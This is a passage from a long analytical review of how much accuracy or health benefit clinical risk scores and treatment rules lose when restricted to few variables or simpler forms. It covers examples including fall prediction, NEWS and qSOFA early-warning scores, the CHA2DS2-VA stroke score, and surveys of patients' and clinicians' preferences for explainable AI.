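Every figure in the study comes from a model that Garcia and colleagues built and used both to find the rules and to score them, so the unrestricted rule was guaranteed to score at least as well as the restricted one. If the model underestimates how much these drugs help people after a heart attack, stopping treatment would harm patients and the restricted rule would be better. The restriction is based on doctors' intuition that sicker patients need at least as much treatment as healthier ones, and it adds medical knowledge that the model may lack.

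In *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension*, Marrero and Yi (2024) used a program that learned a restricted plan from 100,000 simulated lives for each of a few typical patients, instead of calculating the best one exactly. The learned plan lost up to 0.007 QALYs against the unrestricted plan, or about two and a half days, for the patient with the highest blood pressure. For this patient, the program chose two half-dose drugs in the healthy state, while the exact restricted and unrestricted plans both used three. At least part of the loss therefore came from incomplete learning, which more simulated lives should reduce.

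### Rules with fewer variables

Zhang and colleagues restricted their rules to a few variables. Each rule is a weighted sum of those variables, and patients whose total is above zero receive treatment. They chose the variables with an adaptive lasso, then re-estimated the weights of the selected variables without the penalty.

In their simulation, each patient has 20 variables, of which only two determine who benefits. They learned rules from 3,000 patients, tested them on 1,000 others and repeated this 1,000 times. Patients did better under the short rules than under a causal forest, and about as well as under R-learning, another flexible way of estimating treatment effects, although the abstract says the short rules beat both. The short rules' share of correct decisions varied more from run to run than R-learning's, probably because the lasso sometimes dropped one of the two important variables.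 Because only two variables matter for choosing treatment, the simulation favours methods that discard variables. It shows that a short rule can do better than a more flexible one, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

The real data came from the 2,190 migraine patients, who took either galcanezumab (an antibody injection) or another preventive treatment. Zhang and colleagues added variables one at a time, in order of importance, and estimated the value of each resulting rule.

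| Variables in the rule | Estimated value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (galcanezumab for everyone) | 0.47 | not given |
| 1 | 0.65 | −1.12 to 2.42 |
| 7 | 2.11 | 0.50 to 3.73 |
| 11 | 2.70 | 1.19 to 4.22 |
| 15 | 3.03 | 1.52 to 4.54 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that going from 15 variables to seven gives up about a third of the gain over treating everyone with galcanezumab. But they come from the same patients that Zhang and colleagues used to learn the rules, which biases the comparison in favor of the longer rules, and the intervals overlap widely. The unit is also unclear, because the outcome was whether a patient's migraines became substantially less frequent, and the average of a yes/no outcome cannot exceed 1.

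Some shorter rules scored higher than longer ones. The estimated value was 0.98 for a rule with 22 variables, 1.66 for one with 14, and 2.72 for one with ten. Only the ten-variable rule had its weights re-estimated without the penalty, so its higher value may be due as much to that as to having fewer variables. Zhang and colleagues did not apply a causal forest to the migraine patients, so these data cannot be used to estimate how much benefit a short rule gives up compared with an unrestricted one.

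The fifth variable in the seven-variable rule is whether the patient is Black, although Zhang and colleagues had removed ethnicity from the rule on ethical grounds.

### Variables that clinicians chose

The clearest case of a gain from using fewer variables comes from diabetes. *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations* (Ferstad, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studied 281 young people with type 1 diabetes, with an average age of 13. Each wore a sensor that measured glucose every five minutes, or 4,032 times in two weeks. Clinicians regularly reviewed the readings and sent some patients advice, such as to take more insulin before dinner, but did not have time to write to everyone. The treatment rule selected a quarter of the patients to message and the kind of message each would get. The outcome was the change over the following week in the share of time a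 patient's glucose was in the recommended range.

Ferstad and colleagues learned rules from several versions of the data:

- all 48 summary variables, such as average glucose and time spent too low at night
- 14 of these that an algorithm picked because they predicted improvement
- the 13 that clinicians already saw on their dashboard
- eight numbers or four numbers into which an algorithm had compressed the raw readings

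Results were better with the algorithm's 14 variables than with the 48, and better still with the clinicians' 13. Most rules based on the compressed readings did no better than choosing patients at random. Among 95 patients held back for a final test, sending messages according to the best rule raised time in range by an estimated 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.6 to 7.6), or about an hour and a half a day.

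Having few inputs was not enough, since the compressed versions had the fewest of all. The clinicians' list of 13 variables has only six distinct items: average glucose, time in range, its change since the week before, time too low, time far too low and whether the patient uses an insulin pump. Of the other seven, three record which trial the patient had joined and four are yes/no versions of other variables on the list. Clinicians knew from years of practice that these six matter, but an algorithm with data on about 90 patients could not find them from thousands of raw readings.

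The rules based on compressed readings also prioritised patients whose glucose was already well controlled, the reverse of what clinical guidance implies. The rules based on the clinicians' variables favoured patients with high average glucose or a recent drop in time in range.

The best rule was still not readable, because a machine-learning model used the 13 variables to estimate how much each patient would benefit from each kind of message. A clinician could check the inputs and the general pattern but could not work out the ranking by hand. Ferstad and colleagues adjusted for the information clinicians saw when they decided whom to contact. This removes much of the bias in such records, but they accept that some may remain. They expect that compressed readings might become useful with far more patients.

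### When the loss is small and when it is large

Restricting a rule to a few variables gives up little health benefit when one treatment is best for almost everyone. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) used policy trees to decide who should get Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, so that more people would see a primary care doctor. With no limit on how many people could be insured, the trees assigned insurance to nearly everyone, which left little for extra variables to improve.

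In the breast cancer study by Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues, two standard methods that produce a single rule for all patients, Q-learning and outcome-weighted learning, reached estimated changes in the liver enzyme of −2.196 and −2.403, where lower is better. The complex model reached −2.800. Both standard methods learned their rules from limited records, so the gap combines the benefit lost by using one rule for everyone with any benefit lost by learning that rule badly. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues take the gap as a sign of the limits of a single interpretable rule, but the study does not separate the two losses, so it does not establish how much benefit is lost by using one rule.

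The way researchers estimate outcomes can also make a short rule worse. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) gives an example in which doctors treated 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Treatment raises the average outcome of sick patients from 0 to 0.2 and lowers that of healthy patients from 1 to 0.8. The best rule treats only the sick and gives an average outcome of 0.6, and a tree with one question can express it. One method of building trees compares treated and untreated patients within each branch. If it splits on an irrelevant variable, the untreated patients in both branches are mostly healthy, so it estimates that treating nobody gives an average outcome of 0.9. The true figure is 0.5. The method chooses that tree, and the average outcome is 0.1 lower than a one-question tree could achieve. Weighting the patients or using a separate outcome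 model, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids this error.

A restricted rule gives up a lot of health benefit when several variables jointly determine who benefits and the rule leaves some of them out. The evidence for this comes mostly from outside medicine. In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), trees with two levels of questions did markedly better than trees with one. When the researchers relearned the one-question tree on ten overlapping parts of the data, six versions treated people who had finished high school and four treated people with children. The two-level tree used each of these questions for a different part of the population. Limiting the tree to one question forced a choice between two useful variables, and that choice depended largely on chance.

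*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) studied a programme in which applicants qualify if their score passes their department's cut-off. A rule that set a new cut-off for each department raised the estimated value from 0.7944 to 0.8014, while a two-level tree raised it to 0.7984. The tree gave up 43% of the possible improvement, which was itself small. A loss can therefore be a negligible share of the total outcome but a large share of what a better rule could add. The loss in the hypertension study is small by both measures.

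The form of a rule matters too, even when the number of variables stays the same. Suppose a drug helps people over 60 with diabetes who either smoke or have high blood pressure. Two if-then lines with three conditions each describe these patients exactly, but a tree needs four levels of questions, one for each variable. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that shallow trees generally have this weakness. A search limited to two-level trees would miss the rule, and researchers might wrongly conclude that simple rules perform badly for this drug.

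A better search for the rule narrows some of these gaps, though it cannot use a variable that the restriction excludes. In *Optimal Policy Trees*, Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) write that single decision trees have often performed much worse than methods that combine many trees, and that optimizing all of a tree's questions together brings its performance close to theirs. All three worked for Interpretable AI, a company whose business is such models, so independent comparisons would carry more weight.

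Short rules seem most likely to fall behind longer ones when the medical decision is a dose. The right dose of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, can differ tenfold between patients. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) tested trees with one to five levels on 4,490 warfarin patients, and the deeper trees chose the correct dose more often for patients held back for testing. The researchers had calculated the "correct" doses from a published formula and added only a little random variation, so the patient's variables almost completely determined the dose. Rudin accepts that simple models may fall behind in this situation. Real responses to warfarin are noisier than the formula, so the advantage of deep trees would probably be smaller in a clinic. How much smaller depends on how many patients bleed or form clots because of a slightly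 wrong dose, which a count of correct doses does not measure.

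## How much accuracy a risk score loses when variables are removed

It is easier to measure what a risk score loses when it is shortened than what a treatment rule loses, because researchers can compare each of the score's predictions with the patient's actual outcome. This comparison measures the accuracy lost by removing variables, not by making the score interpretable.

Accuracy includes calibration as well as discrimination. Calibration is whether predicted risks match observed ones. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should have the outcome. Researchers often summarise calibration with a slope. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, usually because the model has fitted chance patterns. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond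 Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelking*, note that 56 of the 71 studies in a 2019 review did not report calibration.

### Predicting falls in Scotland

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) predicted falls and related injuries among 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Lothian, Scotland, of whom 8,489 (3.85%) had one within a year. They used a Cox regression, a formula that adds up weighted variables to estimate risk over time. They first trained an opaque model that combines many decision trees, and used SHAP to see how each variable affected its predictions. Based on this, they redesigned the Cox model by dropping some variables, fitting curves instead of straight lines for others, and adding a few terms that combine variables. They did this with 59 candidate variables and again with all 409, and tested each model on the fifth of patients they had held back.

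| Model | Parameters | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 variables, original | 73 | 0.715 | 0.961 |
| 59 variables, redesigned | 70 | 0.719 | 0.962 |
| 409 variables, original | 423 | 0.713 | 0.846 |
| 409 variables, redesigned | 129 | 0.722 | 0.952 |

With 409 candidate variables, the redesigned model dropped 304 and predicted better by both measures. The improvement in calibration matters more. Suppose a typical person has a 3% risk of falling, and a model predicts four times that risk, or 12%, for someone else. With the larger model's calibration slope of 0.846, people with that prediction really have about 3.2 times the typical risk, or 9.7%. With the redesigned model's slope of 0.952, they have about 3.7 times the typical risk, or 11.2%. A clinic that offers help to everyone above 10% would wrongly include such people if it used the larger model.

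Yan and Tsaftaris also added four curves and two joint terms, so the gain did not come from removing variables alone. The smaller model still has 105 variables, far too many to apply by hand. For someone who wants a short score, it is more useful to compare the two redesigned models. Starting from 350 more variables raised the C-index by only 0.003.

### From discrimination to missed cases

A difference in C-index is hard to judge until someone converts it into patients. Suppose a falls service covers 10,000 people like those in Lothian, of whom 385 will fall within a year, and can offer balance classes to the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the scores of people who fall and people who do not follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC fixes the distance d between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

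$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.713 gives d = 0.80, and 0.722 gives d = 0.83. With a cut-off set so that 1,000 people qualify, the number of future fallers among them follows from d. (The calculation treats the C-index as an AUC, which is reasonable for an outcome within one year.)

| AUC | Fallers offered classes | Fallers missed |
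|---|---|---|
| 0.713 | 114 | 271 |
| 0.722 | 119 | 266 |
| 0.73 | 123 | 262 |
| 0.80 | 166 | 219 |

The better Scottish model finds about five more fallers. If the classes prevented one fall in five, it would prevent one more fall a year among 10,000 people. A service that preferred a much shorter score could therefore accept a C-index 0.009 lower with little effect on falls. Raising the C-index from 0.73 to 0.80 finds 43 more fallers, which would matter to any service.

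### How few variables are enough

In many datasets, accuracy stops rising well before all the variables are included. *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care* (Rockwood, 2026) reports on an index that predicts death within a year by counting abnormal laboratory results. The data covered 227,736 emergency visits in Boston and 152,305 in London. Discrimination levelled off at 20 to 40 tests, and the researchers chose 25 common ones. A doctor at the bedside would need help to add up 25 results, which software can collect automatically.

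*Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data* (Vey, Heinze and Kieser, 2026) reports a simulation in which each patient had 15 variables, eight of which influenced a numerical outcome. The researchers varied the number of patients from 100 to 1,000, the amount of noise and the complexity of the relationships. They created 500 datasets for each of the 48 combinations and tested every model on 100,000 new patients. When they then limited each method to the four variables it ranked as most important, at least half of the real predictors were missing, but prediction errors grew only slightly. The variables were correlated, so the four that remained probably carried part of the information in those removed.

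Correlation can also put the wrong variable on a short list. In the more complex settings, one important variable had a U-shaped effect, which a straight-line formula cannot represent. Another variable had no effect of its own but rose and fell with it. Standard regression often chose this stand-in, and about one in five variables on its four-item lists was not a real predictor. The predictions were nearly as good, but a doctor could mistake the stand-in for a cause, as with insulin in Carriero's simulation.

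The number of patients made a large difference. With 100 or 250 patients, regression models made more extreme predictions as they included more variables. Some flexible methods kept nearly all 15 variables regardless of the number of patients. Stepwise regression, an old technique that adds and drops variables one at a time, was usually best at balancing keeping real predictors against discarding irrelevant ones.

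Vey and colleagues also predicted blood loss during 779 liver transplants from up to 17 variables. Seven methods kept between 10 and 16 variables, and their average errors ranged only from 0.824 to 0.841 on a logarithmic scale. The 16-variable model had the largest error and the 10-variable model the next largest, so accuracy was not clearly related to the number of variables within this range.

### Data that arrive too late

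A variable that improves a model on old records can make it worse in daily use. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) used records of 38,656 planned operations at three sites of a London hospital trust to forecast how many patients would need an intensive-care bed afterwards. They used the same tree-based method to build two models. One used 31 routine variables, such as the planned length of the operation, the surgical specialty and blood results. The other used 38, including answers from the pre-operative assessment and the destination that staff had planned for the patient.

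On 5,799 past operations, the larger model had a slightly higher AUC than the smaller one (0.92 against 0.91). The researchers then ran both models silently on live data for three weeks in 2024, covering 710 operations. Both had an AUC of 0.88, and the smaller one forecast the number of beds more accurately at every site. The table gives the typical error in beds per day for forecasts made one day before surgery, for both models and for the existing method, which counts the beds staff have requested.

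| Method | Past records (sites A, B, C) | Live use (sites A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 variables | 1.10, 1.01, 0.71 | 1.28, 1.46, 0.76 |
| 38 variables | 0.98, 1.01, 0.69 | 1.37, 1.62, 0.96 |
| Staff requests | 0.96, 0.92, 0.39 | 1.64, 0.97, 1.16 |

Much of the reversal came from missing data. In the old records, staff had completed 85% to 95% of the assessment and booking fields. In live use, only 45% to 55% were complete when the models needed them, because staff often fill in these forms late. A model trained on those records can learn that a blank field signals a low-risk patient, but on the day before surgery a blank may only mean that staff haven't filled in the form yet. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90% to 95% complete in both settings, so the smaller model lost less accuracy. The same gap explains why staff requests looked excellent in the old records but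 did worse in live use.

The smaller model missed more of the patients who went to intensive care. Of every 100 such patients, it identified 39 in advance and raised about 14 false alarms, while the larger model identified 46 and raised about 25. Both were less well calibrated in live use than on old records. The differences in bed forecasts were small, at 0.09 beds a day at site A, and Hunter and colleagues had too few days of data to calculate a margin of error. At site B, staff requests predicted bed use more accurately than either model.

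A forecast based only on the day of the week and the number of operations was far less accurate, with an error of more than 4.5 beds a day at all three sites. The forecast based on 31 variables did well because staff had recorded them by the time they were needed. Being available in time is a better reason to choose a variable than its contribution to accuracy on old records.

### The same variables in a simpler formula

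Some comparisons that seem to favour short scores compare types of model that use the same variables. *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study that trained models on 4,995,670 operations and tested them on 963,565 later ones. Every model used the same 69 variables. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, had the highest AUC for all four complications studied, from 0.755 to 0.955. Logistic regression had AUCs 0.010 to 0.030 lower.

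Yesil concludes that the mathematics is already good enough. Whether it is depends on how many patients the difference in accuracy affects. In the falls example, an AUC of 0.725 instead of 0.755 means missing about 17 more of the 385 fallers, which a large hospital system might well want to avoid. The study also does not show that 69 variables could be reduced to seven.

The 2019 review that Hu and colleagues cite found that machine learning was, on average, no better than logistic regression in 145 well-conducted comparisons. Like Rudin, they think noisy data favour simple formulas, and they add that clinical datasets are often small, with few variables and mostly straight-line effects. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, may need more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per variable as logistic regression. Simple formulas can also be unreliable, because the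 same person can get a very different risk if researchers develop the formula again with a different sample of the same size. In a 2023 review, 73% of the logistic models used fewer patients than experts recommend.

Shah (2021) used 146,446 stays at four Pennsylvania hospitals to test models that predicted each hour whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within a day. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.042 for a deep neural network and 0.043 for logistic regression, both using electronic records. It was 0.034 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which nurses can add up at the bedside. Simplifying the formula did not reduce accuracy here, but relying on a few vital signs did.

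### Early-warning scores

NEWS gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, and a high total prompts staff to call for help. English hospitals must now use an updated version, NEWS2. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that the score omits age, frailty and laboratory results, among other variables, and produces many false alarms.

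The paper on *MultiCardioNet*, a neural network for intensive care, cites a review of six studies that compared points-based scores with statistical and machine-learning models. The average AUC was 0.73 for the points-based scores and 0.80 for the models. To find one deteriorating patient, staff had to examine 7.1 patients with the points-based scores and 4.9 with the models, so the models would avoid about 220 unnecessary examinations for every 100 deteriorating patients found.

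*Complex models, marginal benefits*, the largest comparison, found a much smaller gain. It studied 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023 and used death within 24 hours as the outcome.

| Score | Variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |
| NEWS | Vital signs and consciousness | 0.902 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
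| XGB-EWS (machine learning) | Vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and medical history | 0.932 |

Replacing blood pressure and temperature with age and sex slightly improved on NEWS, so a score of the same length did a little better with variables that nobody has to measure. The researchers also calculated the net benefit of each score:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

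A doctor who acts at a 5% risk accepts up to 19 false alarms for each true one, so net benefit subtracts one nineteenth of a true alarm for each false alarm. A score that finds two more dying patients but raises 38 more false alarms therefore has no extra net benefit.

At the most favourable threshold, the machine-learning model was better than NEWS by the equivalent of 1.8 more correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients, and NEWS was better than NEWS-Light by 1.7. The 15 hospitals admit about 432,000 patients a year, so the model would identify at most 78 more deaths a year than NEWS, and doctors could prevent only some of those. By comparison, the researchers estimate that dropping the two measurements would free the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year.

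The average combines very different results for low-risk and high-risk patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. For patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, the machine-learning model identified 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS, and NEWS-Light identified 0.1 fewer. For patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, the model identified 78.1 more per 10,000 than NEWS, or one more for every 128 patients, and NEWS-Light identified 60.2 fewer.

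Yesil suggests quick, simplified scoring for low-risk patients and complex models for the others. This is sensible, but staff need blood pressure and temperature to calculate NEWS, which separates the two groups. A hospital would still have to take the full set of measurements on arrival and repeat them often enough to notice when a low-risk patient became high-risk.

A score with more variables is not always better. Edelson, Krumholz and Rhodes (2024) compared three commercial AI scores with three points-based scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. According to Inside Precision Medicine, only one of the AI scores, eCART, predicted deterioration better than the points-based NEWS, with fewer false alarms, in a comparison covering nearly 363,000 ward stays. The widely available Epic Deterioration Index was among the worst of the six.

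NEWS2 adds a separate oxygen scale to NEWS for people whose lungs cannot clear enough carbon dioxide, but it predicted death less accurately than the original score in patients at risk of this condition. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, a study of 251,266 admissions, identified 48,898 such patients. In this group, the C-index for death within 24 hours was 0.860 with NEWS2 and 0.881 with the original score.

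A weak score can still be useful if staff act on it. Xi (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a hospital system in which high values of the Epic index triggered automatic calls to an emergency team. Inpatient mortality was lower with the automatic calls, but this is only an association. The study also did not compare the index with NEWS, so some or all of any benefit may have come from calling a team automatically, which a hospital could do with a simpler score.

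### Three items for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The qSOFA score, which an international group of experts proposed in 2016, gives one point each for a breathing rate of at least 22 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and altered consciousness. Two points suggest a high risk of death.

A three-item score is easy to remember, but it misses patients whom a slightly longer score would catch. An alert patient with an infection who is breathing 30 times a minute, with a temperature of 39.5 °C, a heart rate of 120 and a systolic pressure of 110, has only one point on the three-item qSOFA, which is below the threshold. The same patient has eight points on NEWS (three for breathing rate, two each for temperature and heart rate, and one for blood pressure), which is high enough for an emergency response.

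Most comparisons agree with this example. Riccalton (2025) cites a study of 28 American hospitals in which NEWS was the most efficient of five points-based scores, including qSOFA. *The utility of the rapid emergency medicine score (REMS)* tested four scores in emergency patients with suspected sepsis. REMS, which uses age as well as vital signs, added most to a baseline estimate of the risk of death in hospital. NEWS came second and qSOFA third, although NEWS's advantage over qSOFA was less consistent. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* (Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) found that NEWS had the highest AUC among 50,645 patients, while REMS had better calibration.

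*National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, a meta-analysis of patients with infections outside intensive care, concluded that both NEWS and qSOFA miss enough critically ill patients to delay lifesaving treatment. It recommends repeating NEWS over time instead of relying on the first reading.

Guideline writers have judged that three items are too few for sepsis screening. In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international body that writes sepsis guidelines, recommended against using the three-item qSOFA rather than NEWS or similar scores as the only screening tool. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses NEWS2 in its sepsis guidance. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) describes a study of nine hospitals in which the institute's method identified patients whose risk of death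 rose when antibiotics were late.

### Removing sex from a stroke score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Doctors use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score to decide whether to prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being 65 to 74 and being female, and two points each for a previous stroke and being 75 or older. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for women and renamed the score CHA₂DS₂-VA. The society explained that sex modifies the effect of other risk factors, particularly age, that the extra point complicated practice, and that it did not fit transgender and non-binary patients or people taking sex hormones.

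Removing sex from the CHA₂DS₂-VASc stroke risk score made little difference to its accuracy. Teppo and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 145,000 people in Finland with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation who were not taking anticoagulants. The version with sex predicted strokes better among patients diagnosed in 2007, but its advantage shrank as the difference in stroke risk between women and men narrowed, and it had disappeared by 2018.

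Removing the point for female sex made even less difference to treatment. The society's earlier guideline recommended anticoagulants for men with at least two points and women with at least three. A 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure had three points under that guideline. She now has two, and the threshold is two for everyone, so she still qualifies. Every woman's score and threshold both fell by one, so no recommendation changed, regardless of any change in the C-index.

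The new score would change some recommendations for a doctor who had used a threshold of two for everyone. A healthy 67-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation had two points under the old score and has one under the new, so the recommendation to treat her becomes a suggestion that the doctor consider treatment.

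## How clinicians and patients respond to simple and complex rules

The European Society of Cardiology dropped sex from its stroke score partly because the extra point complicated practice. Much of the case for short rules rests on similar beliefs about people, above all that clinicians will understand a short rule better and so use it better. Researchers have tested such beliefs by asking patients and clinicians what they want from a medical system, and by watching what people do when a model gives them advice.

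### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question, then discuss it and vote. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions.

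The jurors considered two medical decisions, diagnosing a stroke and matching a donated kidney to a patient, and two others, in recruitment and criminal justice. For each, they chose among three hypothetical AI systems. The first was less accurate than human experts, but people could trace all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as the experts, and people could know which variables mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

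| Decision | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who chose accuracy in the medical cases wanted to save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation would help people improve their prospects, for example by telling rejected applicants what they lacked. A few had doubts about opaque medical systems. One feared that doctors would stop trusting their own judgment if a machine was almost always right, and would follow it when it was wrong.

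The kidney vote conflicts with Babic and colleagues' view that scarce treatments call for a readable rule. Thirteen of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for kidney patients to get an explanation, but most of them still voted for the system that gave none.

The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity, and in the other cases from people who would operate the systems. Most importantly, jurors who wanted a full explanation had to accept a system worse than a human expert. They never voted on a readable system that was nearly as accurate as an opaque one, though risk scores often present that choice. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models sometimes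 match complex ones, and suggest that developers could show users the results of both.

### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers repeatedly ask people to choose between invented options that differ in several features, such as accuracy, cost and waiting time. From these choices they estimate a weight for each level of each feature. An option's weights add up to its total appeal, U, and in the standard model the chance that someone picks option 1 over option 2 is

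$$P(1) = \frac{e^{U_1}}{e^{U_1} + e^{U_2}}$$

If the totals are equal, each option gets half the choices. An option whose total is higher by 1 gets 73%.

Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, ran such an experiment with 91 American primary care providers, a group that includes doctors and nurse practitioners. Each chose 15 times between two imaginary AI products for reading screening mammograms, and could also say they preferred a radiologist alone. The products differed in six features: the share of cancers missed, the share of false alarms, the radiologist's role, how understandable the reasoning was, the supporting evidence and the diversity of the patients in the training data.

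Hendrix measures a feature's importance as the gap between the weights of its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these gaps for all features. Using the overall weights, the share of cancers missed accounts for 28% of total importance, false alarms for 18% and understandable reasoning for 16%. Accuracy therefore matters most to these clinicians, but the weights can also be used to estimate how much of it they would give up for other features. The table compares three products that are otherwise identical.

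| Product | Weight for cancers missed | Weight for reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 6% of cancers, nobody understands its reasoning | 1.30 | −0.77 | 0.53 |
| Misses 11%, clinicians understand its reasoning | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Misses 15%, clinicians understand its reasoning | −1.38 | 0.79 | −0.59 |

A clinician with these average weights would choose the second product over the first 58% of the time, accepting five more missed cancers in every hundred in exchange for reasoning that clinicians can follow. The same clinician would choose the first product over the third 75% of the time, so nine more missed cancers in every hundred would usually be too many. The 58% is close enough to half that a different sample could reverse the preference for the second product over the first.

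Respondents disagreed more than these averages suggest. Hendrix sorted them statistically into three groups. The largest group (45%) cared at least twice as much about missed cancers as about anything else. Another 24% mainly wanted a radiologist to confirm every image, and the remaining 31% gave all six features similar weight. The sample may not represent American primary care, because only 22 people responded to the 350 invitations Hendrix posted, and the other 69 heard about the survey from someone else.

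Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, ran a conjoint survey of 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent made 12 choices among three AI systems for diagnosis or treatment, and could reject all three. Respondents gave the most weight to a doctor keeping final responsibility (46.8% of the total), followed by explainability (27.3%), testing for discrimination (14.8%) and performance (6.6%). On performance and explainability combined, a system that matches a doctor on both scores 0.79, while one that performs significantly better but gives no explanation scores −0.57.

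Danish respondents seem to have reached the opposite conclusion from the English juries, but every system in the Danish survey performed at least as well as a doctor. The weight people give a feature depends on the range of levels they are offered, and people who know that every system is good have less reason to worry about accuracy. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse systems would probably have raised the weight of performance. They also described performance in words, such as "somewhat better", so respondents could not tell how many more patients would get a wrong result in exchange for an explanation.

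Differences in range cannot account for every result that favours explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. In the same survey, 41.6% of patients would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions.

In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments from 27 studies, including the Danish and American ones. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 combinations of disease and use. Explainability ranked last in one study and first in another, from South Africa, but the South African study did not include effectiveness among its features. For decision-support systems, which are the closest to treatment rules, features of use such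 as speed and presentation ranked first in four of seven cases.

Clinicians, patients and the public all ranked effectiveness highest. Clinicians also cared about response time and how they interact with a system, while patients and the public cared about cost, and the public also cared about who is responsible. Doctors seem to want explanations more than patients do. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. They suggest that patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement, whereas doctors have to answer for the decision and may want to justify it to the patient.

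None of this evidence shows that people want rules with few variables. In the juries, a full explanation meant that people could trace all of a system's reasoning, and a readable rule with forty variables would allow that. In the Danish survey, the standard was that a decision be as explainable as a doctor's, and in Hendrix's experiment it was that clinicians could understand the rationale. A complex model with a good explanation might meet the last two standards. The review's thirteen categories of features include privacy, cost and presentation, but not the number of variables.

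### Collecting a variable and understanding a rule

A variable can take a clinician effort to measure and enter, and also effort to understand what it does in the rule. Shortening a rule can reduce one kind of effort without affecting the other.

If entering a variable takes ten seconds and a doctor sees 30 patients a day, a rule with three variables takes 15 minutes of typing a day, and one with 20 takes an hour and 40 minutes. If software copies the values from the hospital record, neither rule requires typing, but the longer one is still just as hard to understand. The 25-test frailty index is quick to apply for this reason, while NEWS is shorter but needs nurses to take measurements.

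*Clinicians' Voice* cites interviews in which practitioners worried that fitting AI tools into their routine would add to their workload. They also asked for more guidance on interpreting explanations. In the London bed-forecasting study, staff often made the extra entries too late for the model to use.

### Two variables against eight

The best-known direct test of whether fewer variables help people use a model was done with people recruited online, not clinicians. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York City apartments, in most cases with help from a model.

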